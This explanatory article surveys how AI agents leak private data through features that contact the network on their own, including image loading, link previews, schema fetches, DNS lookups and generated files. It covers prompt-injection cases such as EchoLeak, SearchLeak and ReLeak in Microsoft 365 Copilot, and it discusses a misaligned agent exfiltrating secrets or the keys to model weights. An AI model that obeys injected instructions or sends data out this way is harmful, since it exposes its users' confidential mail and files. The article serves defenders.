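# Data leaks through software features that contact the network on their own: the risk from AI agents and what network controls can stop

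## Ordinary features that contact the network without being asked

Data exfiltration is the movement of data out of a computer system to someone who should not have it. The textbook case is an intruder who copies files to another machine, but data can also leave as a by-product of software that works as its makers intended. Mail programs load pictures from remote servers, chat apps fetch the titles of linked pages, and code editors download reference files in the background. These are implicit requests, which are network requests that a feature sends as a side effect, without a person or agent explicitly asking for them.

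Implicit requests became a separate security problem when companies connected large language models to private mail, documents and code. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search a mailbox, edit files or run programs for a user. If an agent writes a web address that a software feature then loads, it can include data it has read in the address, and the request sends that data to the server at that address. Since 2023, researchers have demonstrated such leaks in products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and many smaller companies.

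### What happens when software loads an address

Before a browser can load `weather.example/forecast?city=leeds&day=tuesday`, a page on an imaginary weather site, the computer needs the numeric network address of the machine behind the name `weather.example`. It sends a query to a resolver, a server that an internet provider or employer usually runs. The resolver queries a series of other servers until it reaches the name server that the site's owner controls, then sends the numeric address back to the computer. This system is called the Domain Name System, or DNS.

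The browser then connects to the weather server and sends a request containing the rest of the address, which is the page (`forecast`) and the details after the question mark. The server returns a page and, on most sites, logs the time, the caller's network address, the name of the calling program and the text of the request.

A web address can carry a message to whoever runs the site as well as identify the destination. If the address includes a request for Tuesday's forecast for Leeds, the site's owner can read that request in the server log, even though nobody filled in a form. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it hides the request from people along the way but the server still has to read it.

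The DNS lookup can carry information too. Suppose the site gave every city its own name, such as `leeds.weather.example`. The query for that name would go to the site owner's name server, so the owner could learn which city someone was looking up even if a firewall blocked the page request.

### Links that people wrote and links that agents write

These features posed little risk while people wrote the links. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, messaging apps introduced link previews, the title and thumbnail that appear under a shared link, for links that users had chosen to share. Someone who pastes a link into a chat has usually looked at it, and the site's owner learns little more than that the page is being shared. Fetching schemas in code editors was similarly harmless. The programmer or a colleague picked the schema, a file that sets out what another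 file may contain, and the editor downloaded it to underline mistakes as the programmer typed.

When an agent writes a link, we can't assume that the author knows what the link contains and doesn't want to leak it. The link's text can depend on anything the agent has read, which may include both a confidential contract and a stranger's email containing instructions. Prompt injection is text in an email, page or file that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. It works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

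Like prompt injection, the older flaw SQL injection mixes trusted commands with untrusted data, but in database queries. In *Trust No AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024) points out that developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but no equivalent for prompt injection. A stranger without access to a mailbox can therefore influence the web address that an agent writes, while the agent supplies the mailbox's contents. If the app then loads the address automatically, the user has no chance to decline. PromptArmor notes that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click.

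Makers of AI coding tools were slow to check their old features for this risk. Ari Marzouk, who found more than 30 flaws in such tools and named them IDEsaster, told The Hacker News (2025) that developers treat the features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

### History: image leaks in chatbots, 2023 and 2024

The first chatbot leaks came through images. Many chatbots turn text containing an image address into a displayed image, which the reader's browser loads at once. Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko each described the resulting leak in 2023, and Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, in Bing Chat, according to *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. By December 2024 Rehberger had reported eleven affected products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. The usual fix was to stop loading images from unknown sources, as GitHub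 did for Copilot Chat (Willison, 2024, *GitHub Copilot Chat*). In August 2024 Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relayed Rehberger's warning that link previews in Slack and Discord opened a similar route. Some fixes were incomplete. OpenAI's first one left ChatGPT's mobile apps exposed, and the root cause kept recurring more than two years after the first report, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

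### Three conditions for a leak

A leak through an implicit request can happen only when an agent has access to private data, a reason to send that data, and a way to send it out. A chatbot that has read nothing private can load a stranger's images without leaking private data, and an agent that reads a mailbox on a machine with no network connection cannot send the contents anywhere.

Willison calls his version of this list the "lethal trifecta". His middle item, exposure to untrusted content, is narrower. It fits prompt injection, where hostile text gives the agent a reason to leak data. The broader wording also covers an agent that has a reason of its own.

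Two of these conditions are hard for a defender to remove. Removing private data usually defeats the purpose of the product, since people want an email assistant to read their email. Removing untrusted content is hardly easier, because anyone can send an email. When the security company Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could lead the AI code editor Cursor to leak a secret, Cursor recommended connecting only to sources with trusted content. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, thought this advice hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

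Filters that try to spot hostile text help, but an attacker can keep rewording until something passes, so Willison regards a product that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by web security standards. The remaining option is to block the route by which data leaves. Embrace The Red describes this as the only one of the three that a vendor can realistically enforce, and vendors have mostly acted accordingly.

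In his essay, Willison describes the ways a tool can communicate externally as "almost limitless". Closing any single route is fairly easy, but knowing that no others remain is much harder. The disclosures of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved routes that someone had overlooked.

### Features with a published leak

A defender also needs to know which machine sends the request, because an office firewall can only stop traffic that crosses the office network. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Office programs, could write a small web page and display it beside the chat. The user's browser then fetched outside resources named in the page. The preview removed ordinary image tags but allowed other kinds of resource. Rehberger reported this in October 2025, and Microsoft resolved it on 5 March 2026, according to the Embrace The Red timeline.

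Requests for link previews often come from a messaging company's server rather than the user's own network. PromptArmor, a security company, set up a test site and recorded which programs fetched previews of it, including Slack's and Telegram's automated fetchers. An employer that inspected all traffic leaving its offices could miss such requests. OpenClaw, a popular agent that people talk to through messaging apps, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration, though users can switch the previews off.

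The security company Varonis found a mixture of the two in a Copilot flaw it named SearchLeak. The victim first had to click a link. The victim's browser then loaded an image through a Bing service that Microsoft's rules permitted, and Bing's server fetched the final address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Schema requests start on the programmer's own computer. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail*, versions of Cursor before 0.51.0 downloaded schemas by default. An agent that wrote a suitable file could therefore trigger a web request without the user's confirmation.

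*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a leak through DNS lookups from the sandbox, a restricted environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the sandbox, but DNS lookups still worked, and resolvers passed the names being looked up to servers outside it. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026.

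The newest disclosure concerns files and code that an assistant generates. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It came a year after EchoLeak, an earlier leak in the same product. All three leaks were zero-click, meaning that the victim did not have to click or approve anything at the moment of the leak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox failed. Microsoft patched the routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026. Simonovich's team at Cato AI Labs knows of no real attacks that used them.

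| Feature | What triggers the request | Which machine sends it | Who could see it in a log | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image loading | The app displays an answer that contains an image address | The user's device; in SearchLeak, a Bing server made the final fetch | Whoever runs the server at the image address | Varonis |
| Link preview | An agent posts a message that contains a link | Often the messaging company's server | Whoever runs the linked site; the messaging company | PromptArmor |
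| Schema fetching | An agent writes a file that names a schema on another server | The programmer's computer, through the editor | Whoever runs the schema's server; an employer that records outbound traffic | NVD |
| DNS lookup | Code in a sandbox looks up a domain name | The sandbox, after which resolvers pass the query on | Whoever runs the domain's name server; the resolvers' operators | Check Point Research |
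| HTML preview | The chat window displays a web page that the agent wrote | The user's browser | Whoever runs the server that holds the page's outside resources | Embrace The Red |
| Background processing of generated files | The assistant saves a file or runs code while it answers | For code, the vendor's sandbox; for saved files, probably the vendor's servers | Whoever runs the receiving server; the vendor, if it records outbound traffic | AIAIAI.FYI |

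The person or company whose data leaks rarely appears in the fourth column. When a vendor's sandbox or a messaging company's server sends the request, the victim may have no record of it.

### Rules about where requests may go

Egress is network traffic that leaves a system, and egress controls restrict or record it. The strictest common rule, default-deny, blocks all outbound traffic except to explicitly permitted destinations, which are listed in an allowlist. A website can similarly restrict the browser with a content security policy (CSP), which specifies where the browser may load images, fonts and other content from. A CSP governs only the browser, so it doesn't affect a sandbox's lookups or a messaging company's preview server.

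Even inside the browser, a CSP doesn't stop leaks through the domains it permits. Salesforce's agent product had a CSP that still permitted a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered the domain and received the data. Superhuman, an email app, permitted a Google address that also hosts forms, which anyone can create to store data sent to them. Both companies fixed the problem, and Willison recounts both cases. He also describes a default allowlist in Google's code editor Antigravity that included a public service for recording incoming requests. Microsoft's CSP varied with the site that hosted Copilot, and Embrace The Red concluded that it was not a reliable boundary.

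These allowlists all limited where data could be sent, but not who could read it there. A large, respectable domain may have millions of customers, each able to read the data sent to their own part of it. A short list of servers that one organisation fully controls is a much stronger defence than a long list of well-known domains.

Anthropic tried a different kind of rule for Claude's web fetch tool, restricting who may write the address. Claude could fetch an address that the user had typed or a search had returned, but could not compose its own, which blocks the ordinary leak whatever the destination. The rule had an exception for links inside pages Claude had already fetched, and Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could exploit it. Anthropic has since removed the exception, as Willison reported in July 2026.

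### Whose reason, and what is worth sending

In every case so far, the reason to send the data came from outside the agent. A compromised agent is one that an outsider steers, usually through prompt injection, while a misaligned agent pursues aims its developers did not intend, with no outsider involved. None of the disclosures above shows an agent leaking data for its own purposes, or is evidence that one would.

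They are still evidence about the routes, because a route works the same way whatever the motive. The wording of the NVD entry on Cursor fits both an agent hijacked by an outsider and a misaligned one, since it refers to "a malicious agent" and gives prompt injection as an example of how one might arise. Not every defence works against both. Filtering out hostile emails does not stop a misaligned agent, which doesn't need one, but blocking the connection stops either kind. A misaligned agent would also have to find somewhere to send the data where it would be of some use, whereas an outsider already has a server and can read the data in its log.

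The harm a route can do also depends on the size of the data someone wants to move. A password, an access key or a summary fits easily into a single web address. In Check Point Research's demonstration, the receiving server got a patient's identity and the model's medical assessment, which would be worth more to many thieves than the full laboratory report. An alarm triggered only by large transfers would miss all of these.

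Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. They are far larger than passwords and keys. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and moving it at two thousand bytes per request would take half a billion requests. That much traffic is hard to overlook, so limits on volume offer real protection for weights, though almost none for passwords. A company also has no way to recall a copied model, whereas it can cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft.

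A short secret can still unlock a large one. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let the agent leak links to files in the user's online storage. Each link was short, but anyone who had it could download the whole file without logging in. A key to the storage where a laboratory keeps its weights would present the same danger if that storage accepted connections from outside. The implicit request would only have to carry the key, which an attacker could then use to download the weights.

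## Images and generated files in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search any emails, chats and files that the employee using it can open, and anyone outside the company can add text to these by sending an email. The main defence is therefore to block the ways data can leave. Researchers published three sets of leaks in the product between June 2025 and December 2026. Microsoft fixed them all, and the sequence gives some idea of how much each fix achieved.

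### EchoLeak, June 2025

Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

The attack started with an email that the victim never had to open. When the victim later asked Copilot about something else, such as the state of a project, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put confidential details from the documents into the address of an image in its answer. The app tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer, and the victim saw at most a broken picture. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM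 Scope Violation" and warns that other assistants that retrieve documents may have the same weakness.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public accounts. Microsoft had three defences against such a leak. A classifier screened incoming text for hostile instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy (CSP) limited which sites the browser could load images from. Aim Labs got past the classifier and the link filter with careful wording and formatting.

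The CSP was the sounder defence because it didn't depend on recognising hostile text. It stopped the browser from requesting images from servers the policy didn't allow, whatever the image address contained.

However, the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that uses its own servers to fetch previews of web pages. The browser allowed a request to this service because Teams was a permitted site. The Teams server, which the CSP didn't govern, then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data in the web address. By permitting this service, Microsoft had in effect permitted every site the service would contact.

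Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to make a request. Reviewers of an allowlist can easily miss it because the company owns the domain and the service has a legitimate use. With this weakness, an allowlist can fail even if every server on it belongs to one trusted organisation.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Copilot also began to strip some links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

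Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) a critical score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the settings behind both scores. Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack is easy, works over the internet, requires neither an account nor any action by the victim, and seriously compromises confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the harm reached beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data.

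Both calculations start with 3.9 points for ease of attack. NVD adds 3.6 for impact, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft adds 4.7 and treats the harm as crossing into another system, so the formula multiplies its total by 1.08, which gives 9.3 after rounding up. Microsoft's treatment seems the better fit, because a flaw in an assistant exposed mail and files that other services store.

### SearchLeak, June 2026

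Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes a leak through Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. This time the victim had to click a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a mail filter that judges links by their domain would probably have let it through. The link also contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions as well as something to look up. Copilot found an email and put its title into an image address.

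A Microsoft safeguard turned images in answers into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. Browsers display an answer as it arrives, so the browser had already requested the image before the safeguard ran. Varonis recommends cleaning the output at the moment it is displayed.

The CSP then failed as it had in EchoLeak, because it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. Varonis points out that request forgery and badly timed clean-up are both old, well-documented flaws. The attack was new in that the assistant would write the address for an outsider.

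Leaking just an email's title is a risk because titles often contain login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes can stay valid for several minutes, long enough for a thief to use them. The attack could also reach calendar entries and any indexed files the victim had permission to read.

Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and fixed it on its own servers. It found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis does not say whether Microsoft changed the handling of queries, the timing of the clean-up, the permission for Bing, or more than one of them. SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it but could have left the others in place.

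The severity ratings were again confusing. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, rates the flaw critical but gives it a base score of 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a score of 7.5 from NVD, whereas The Next Web found 6.5 in both official records and attributed the medium score to the click the attack requires.

The click explains only part of the gap between 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3. Adding a required click to NVD's settings for EchoLeak gives exactly 6.5. Microsoft therefore appears to have left out the crossing into other systems, which it had counted for EchoLeak a year earlier, although the data again came from other services. Comparing the two scores would have misled anyone trying to judge whether Copilot was becoming safer.

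### ReLeak, December 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the Aim researchers who had found EchoLeak now worked as Cato AI Labs. They told Microsoft about three more leak routes in Copilot between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Simonovich published them together on 3 December.

Like EchoLeak, all three began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

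One route in ReLeak used images and needed no clicks. The browser loaded a picture from Copilot's answer, and Bing's servers passed the confidential data to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026).

Data could also leak through files that Copilot created. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document, which can contain links to outside content. Microsoft's servers process files in the company's online storage in the background. In the researchers' tests, this processing sent data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

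No CSP could have stopped that leak, because no browser was involved. A security team that recorded only what happened during the Copilot conversation would also have missed it, because the request came later and from a different machine.

The remaining route was Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox in which the assistant runs Python programs. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but Antipov reports that the researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. This was not an implicit request, since the code explicitly sent the data, but it belongs with the other routes because the defender relied on a block that failed, as OpenAI did with DNS lookups from ChatGPT's sandbox. The flaw's CVSS score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot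 Studio can also use the code interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

| Way out | Catalogue number | What contacted the outside server | Patch date in 2026 | Days from report to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing's servers | 15 November | 87 to 109 |
| Link in a file that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's file-processing servers | 11 November | 83 to 105 |
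| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | The sandbox | 17 September | 28 to 50 |

The last column gives ranges because Cato sent its reports over about three weeks. Microsoft closed the sandbox route much sooner than the others, possibly because a sandbox should have no outside traffic, so blocking it breaks nothing. Bing's image search and document processing have legitimate uses that a hasty fix could disrupt. Even so, the image route stayed open for at least nearly three months after the report, and Varonis had already publicly reported a similar leak through Bing in June.

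Microsoft made all three repairs on its own servers, and Faisal reports that customers didn't need to do anything. When it published, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. This is only partly reassuring, because Cato does not run Copilot. Microsoft is better placed to know, since its servers made the final request in every case.

### Whether image loading is a vulnerability

Microsoft accepted all of these reports as vulnerabilities. It had been less receptive in autumn 2025, when the security company Checkmarx reported a leak in what it called Microsoft Copilot Chat, apparently the assistant for programmers rather than the one in Microsoft 365. According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, the assistant read a hostile online resource and then tried to display an image whose address contained a secret key from the programmer's environment. The image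 never appeared on screen, but the request for it still reached the researchers' server.

Microsoft closed the report on 4 November 2025 without a fix. It replied that the behaviour required several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably across environments and came with warnings. It also cited a principle it called "Workplace Trust", under which users review and trust the code they choose to run. It still passed the report to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

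Microsoft's reasons concern how likely the leak is and who should prevent it, not whether loading an image can send data away. This can be consistent with its treatment of EchoLeak. In that case, a stranger's email arrived uninvited and the victim did nothing unusual, whereas a programmer usually chooses which project to open and can refuse after a warning.

The argument about trust is weaker when the assistant reads the web. Checkmarx says the attack only requires the agent to rely on an online resource that the attacker controls, such as an article, though it admits that getting the agent to read it can be difficult. Reviewing the code in a project doesn't protect a programmer from an article that the assistant fetches later. The 2024 fix at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had also shown that at least one coding assistant could block such images.

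Google's Gemini assistant identifies images from outside addresses and does not display them, so these images cannot leak data as they did in EchoLeak. Checkmarx therefore tested ordinary links in Gemini's answers, which send data out only if the user clicks them. It reported the problem on 5 October 2025. Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix, adding that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

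Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service has already flagged as malicious. Checkmarx points out that this can't catch a domain an attacker has only just registered. It accepts that a full fix may be infeasible but thinks Google should warn users about a risk it has left them to manage.

The effect of each restriction on usefulness probably explains much of Google's position. An assistant that never loads outside images is still useful, but one that can't link to web pages would be much less so. Users also have a chance to notice a strange address before they click a link, although few people inspect long ones. Images load without a click, so users get no such chance, and the case for blocking outside images by default seems strong whatever a vendor calls the problem.

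### What each fix closed

The published record suggests that Microsoft mostly closed individual routes. After EchoLeak, it could have looked for every permitted service that fetches web addresses for others. According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs had already explored a second such service, in SharePoint, before it chose Teams. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing to fetch addresses in the same way. In June 2026 Varonis advised companies to review their allowlists for this type of service, and by 20 August Cato had reported another leak through Bing.

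The disclosures can also be read in a way that is more favourable to Microsoft. None of the attacks disclosed later used the Teams service, so the EchoLeak repair may well have worked. Microsoft hasn't published a full account of its changes, and it may have closed other routes that no outsider found. Repeated disclosures can also partly reflect how many researchers are studying a popular product.

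The evidence doesn't fully support The Next Web's claim that each of three disclosures bypassed protections that the previous fix should have established. One of the three, Reprompt, is an earlier Varonis finding that Microsoft patched in January 2026. It affected the consumer version of Copilot, so it doesn't show that a repair to the business version failed. The reappearance of Bing in ReLeak is better evidence, because the product and the intermediary were the same as before.

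Copilot has had other flaws besides the three named cases. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers one that could disclose information and has the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak, and GCVE (2026) lists another from May 2026. Neither entry describes how the data would leave, so neither can be counted as another image leak. CoSnitch, a Varonis finding from August 2026, involved a malicious link and Copilot's stored memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed that flaw on its servers too.

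*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of the leaks already known from other products. A vendor that treated it as a fault in one Teams service would have missed most of the lessons from those earlier leaks.

Preventing all image leaks would require a rule that also covers addresses nobody has thought of yet. The simplest such rule is to refuse to display outside images, as Google does. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed media proxy, a server that fetches a picture only if its address has a valid, unexpired signature. The product would have to avoid signing addresses that the model had written, because otherwise the proxy could be used to leak data, as Teams and Bing could.

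Reddy and Gujral compared eight measures against the steps of EchoLeak. They expected any one of a strict CSP, a signed proxy, a list of permitted addresses or human approval of outside content to stop the zero-click leak. They did not expect separating outside text from trusted text in the model's input, or monitoring outbound traffic, to stop it. They based these predictions on reasoning and ran no experiments, but SearchLeak and ReLeak partly support the prediction about a strict CSP. A CSP helps only if it is strict enough to exclude services that forward requests.

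Blocking every leak through images would still have left two of ReLeak's three routes open. When Copilot only wrote answers, defenders could focus on what the browser loaded. Once it could also save documents and run programs, Microsoft had to control traffic from its file-processing servers and its sandbox too, and a rule for one did not affect the others. According to Faisal, each new ability becomes "a new way for data to leave". A company could avoid this by requiring every new feature to start with no outside network access and justifying each exception before release, though some features would then take longer to ship and be less convenient to use.

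The Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. For prompt injection, this is hard to dispute, because a stranger could still direct Copilot's work by email 18 months after the first report. Repairing routes one at a time may also become less effective as searching for them becomes easier. Antipov reports that AI agents helped find the ReLeak weaknesses. Under the researchers' direction, the agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next round of tests. Microsoft can run the same kind of search on its own features before release.

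## Link previews in messaging apps

In EchoLeak, data passed through a Teams service designed to fetch link previews, but Copilot had to display an image to trigger it. An agent that talks to people through a messaging app can trigger a preview request just by posting a link.

### How an app makes a preview

Slack's developer guide *Unfurling links in messages* describes how the workplace messaging app creates link previews. When a message contains a full web address, Slack's servers request the page to determine whether it holds text, a picture or a video. They look in the page's code for a title, a description and a picture that the site's owner has supplied for previews. They also fetch the picture, if there is one, and the app shows the preview under the message. By default, Slack does this for messages from apps as well as from people.

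Fetching from a central server protects readers' privacy, because the site's owner sees only a single visit from a Slack program. If every reader's device fetched the page, the owner would learn the network address of everyone in the channel who saw the link. Slack also fetches and stores pictures for its users, partly to hide details such as team and project names from the sites that host the pictures. In both cases, the site still receives the web address being requested.

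The arrangement also puts the request out of an employer's reach. Suppose an agent on a company laptop posts a link to Slack. The laptop connects to Slack, which the company permits, and then Slack's server contacts the outside site from Slack's own network. A firewall on the laptop or in the office sees only the first connection. A default-deny rule makes no difference as long as the allowlist includes Slack, and without Slack on the list the agent couldn't post at all. An employer that decrypts and inspects outgoing messages could find the link in the text, but it would have to hold the message back before Slack received it. (Where an app makes previews on the sender's own device, a local firewall has a better chance.)

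Readers can remove a preview from a message or choose not to see previews. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* describes these as display choices. Neither is a security control, because Slack has already fetched the page by the time someone removes a preview, and one reader's display preference doesn't guarantee that the server won't fetch a link that others in the channel can see.

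### A private channel with a way out

In August 2024, PromptArmor found that Slack AI, the search assistant built into Slack, could show a user a link with private data in its address. Willison (2024) explains in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that the data leaked only if the user clicked the link. When link previews are on, a messaging app fetches links without a click, so avoiding strange links does not protect the user.

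A Slack connector published by Anthropic shows how easily a developer can overlook link previews. Anthropic released it as an example when it introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. The connector let an agent read and post Slack messages but did not turn off previews for the messages it posted. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes the consequences.

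Even if a company restricted the connector to posting in one private channel, an agent that had read a hostile document could still send data outside the company. The restriction limited who could read the agent's messages, but Slack's servers still fetched the links in them, as they did anywhere else. Someone who had set up this restriction might reasonably let the agent post without asking for approval each time, because only colleagues could read the channel.

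Rehberger reported the problem on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons, and did not patch it. At the time, people were downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Embrace The Red infers that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations, but download counts are a poor guide to this because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The fix is only two settings, which a developer has to add to both the function that posts messages and the one that replies to them. Anyone still running a copy has to make the change themselves or switch to a maintained connector.

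### PromptArmor's public test

PromptArmor's February 2026 report covered agents that people talk to directly in a chat. Its main example was OpenClaw in its default Telegram configuration. Such an agent can leak data just by replying to its own user, without posting in a shared channel or writing to a stranger, and the data may be sent before the user finishes reading the reply.

PromptArmor also invited the public to test other pairings of agent and app. Its test site displayed a log of the data in each address and the program that fetched it. Participants could "claim" an entry by reporting which agent had posted the link, and could also report pairings that had produced no preview. PromptArmor turned the reports into charts of risky and apparently safe combinations, and has since closed the test.

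In *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents) and Slack with certain bots among the susceptible combinations of messaging app and agent.

A positive result in such a test is fairly good evidence that a leak is possible. If Slack's preview program requested an address containing someone's data from the test site, at least one setup allowed it. The log identified the program that fetched the page but not the agent that wrote the link. PromptArmor relied on participants to identify the agent, and they may have been using an old version or unusual settings.

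The number of reports is a poor guide to which combination is most dangerous. People chose whether to take part and tested whatever they already used, so a popular agent would collect more reports than an obscure one with the same flaw. Because nobody counted how many people tried each combination, the charts can't show a failure rate or the share of users at risk.

Reports that a combination is safe are even weaker evidence. The agent may have declined to write the link during the test, or its owner may have already turned previews off. Slack also caches responses for around 30 minutes, so testing the same address again within that time might not add a log entry. To call a combination safe, a tester would need to know its settings and repeat the test with new addresses.

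The test also did not measure how easily a stranger could hijack each agent. It covered what happens after the agent posts the link. A company can still use the result to see whether it is relying entirely on the model to resist hostile text.

### Turning previews off

OpenClaw has a `linkPreview` setting for Telegram, and PromptArmor found that data stopped reaching its test site once a user set this to false. But OpenClaw's documentation for releases from late April 2026, about two months after the report, still lists previews as on by default, and a user who hasn't read about the problem has no reason to look for the setting.

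On Slack, an app can prevent link previews in a message it posts by setting both `unfurl_links` (for pages of text) and `unfurl_media` (for pictures, video and audio) to false. Setting only one to false isn't enough, because Slack has to fetch a link to determine which kind of content it leads to. Rehberger described these settings in 2024 as a simple remedy for agents.

These instructions apply to one message at a time, so if a developer later adds another way of posting and forgets to include them, previews come back without warning. The instructions are safest in a single piece of code that every message passes through and that the agent can't edit.

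Slack's guide now includes a short note advising developers to consider disabling previews for messages from a language model. The passage Rehberger quoted from the guide in 2024 said only that previews were on by default. They still are, so the note protects only users whose developers act on it.

Turning off previews in a chat with an agent removes only a thumbnail, and the user can still open the link. Previews are therefore much easier to give up than a feature like web search, which many agents need to do their work.

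### Who should fix it

Apostol reports that PromptArmor puts the responsibility largely on the messaging platforms, but PromptArmor's own account divides it more evenly between the platforms and agent developers. PromptArmor wants the platforms to let developers control previews, and agent developers to use that control or pass the choice on to users. It would also like settings for individual chats or channels, so that a company could make a channel safe for agents regardless of what each agent's developer had done.

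The argument for having the agent's developer turn off previews is that the developer knows a model wrote the message. Slack can see that an app posted it, but can't easily tell a language model's answer from a calendar reminder or a notice that a website is down. If Slack turned off previews for all apps, many that pose no such risk would lose a useful feature. Slack and Telegram also already let developers suppress previews.

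There are far more agent developers than messaging companies. Even Anthropic, which has extensive experience with prompt injection, published a connector with link previews left on and later abandoned it. Small developers will presumably make the same mistake, and some will also abandon their software. A safer default set by the messaging platform would cover all of them at once.

Slack has already inconvenienced outside developers to prevent leaks. It changed its limits on how fast apps from outside its official Marketplace can make certain requests, to protect customers from bulk exfiltration by apps it had not vetted. Those limits do not stop leaks through previews, because a single preview request can carry a password. Slack could adopt a comparable rule for previews by requiring developers to state whether a language model writes an app's messages, and turning previews off by default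 if it does. Some developers would answer wrongly, but fewer customers would depend on someone having read a note in a guide.

Embrace The Red similarly argues that developers should turn previews off by default in any AI connector that posts to a messaging app, with an option to allow them for chosen domains. As earlier cases showed, the list of allowed domains would need to exclude sites where strangers can collect data and sites that forward requests elsewhere.

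Users and administrators are in the worst position to prevent these leaks, but under the current defaults the job often falls to them. They can change a setting once they know about it, but they didn't write the agent and can't see the messaging company's traffic.

### Silent Egress: previews that bring instructions in

Previews can also put hostile text in front of an agent. Many assistants fetch a page when its address appears in a conversation and add the title, description and some of the text to the model's input. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured attacks in which the preview brought in the instructions and the agent then sent the data out by explicitly using a web tool. In PromptArmor's report, published the same month, the data left by a different route.

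The researchers, who work at eBay, built a small assistant around qwen2.5:7b, a model with about seven billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2024. They placed made-up secrets in the model's input. The user always asked the assistant to summarise a page, and the assistant's software fetched the page and added its contents to the same input. The page contained instructions to send the secrets to the researchers' server, which recorded whatever it received.

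The team varied where the instructions appeared in the page, whether the page arrived directly or through redirects, and whether the data left in one request or several. Splitting the data across requests made simple inspection of individual requests less effective. The team ran each of the 16 resulting setups 30 times, and data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives about 89%).

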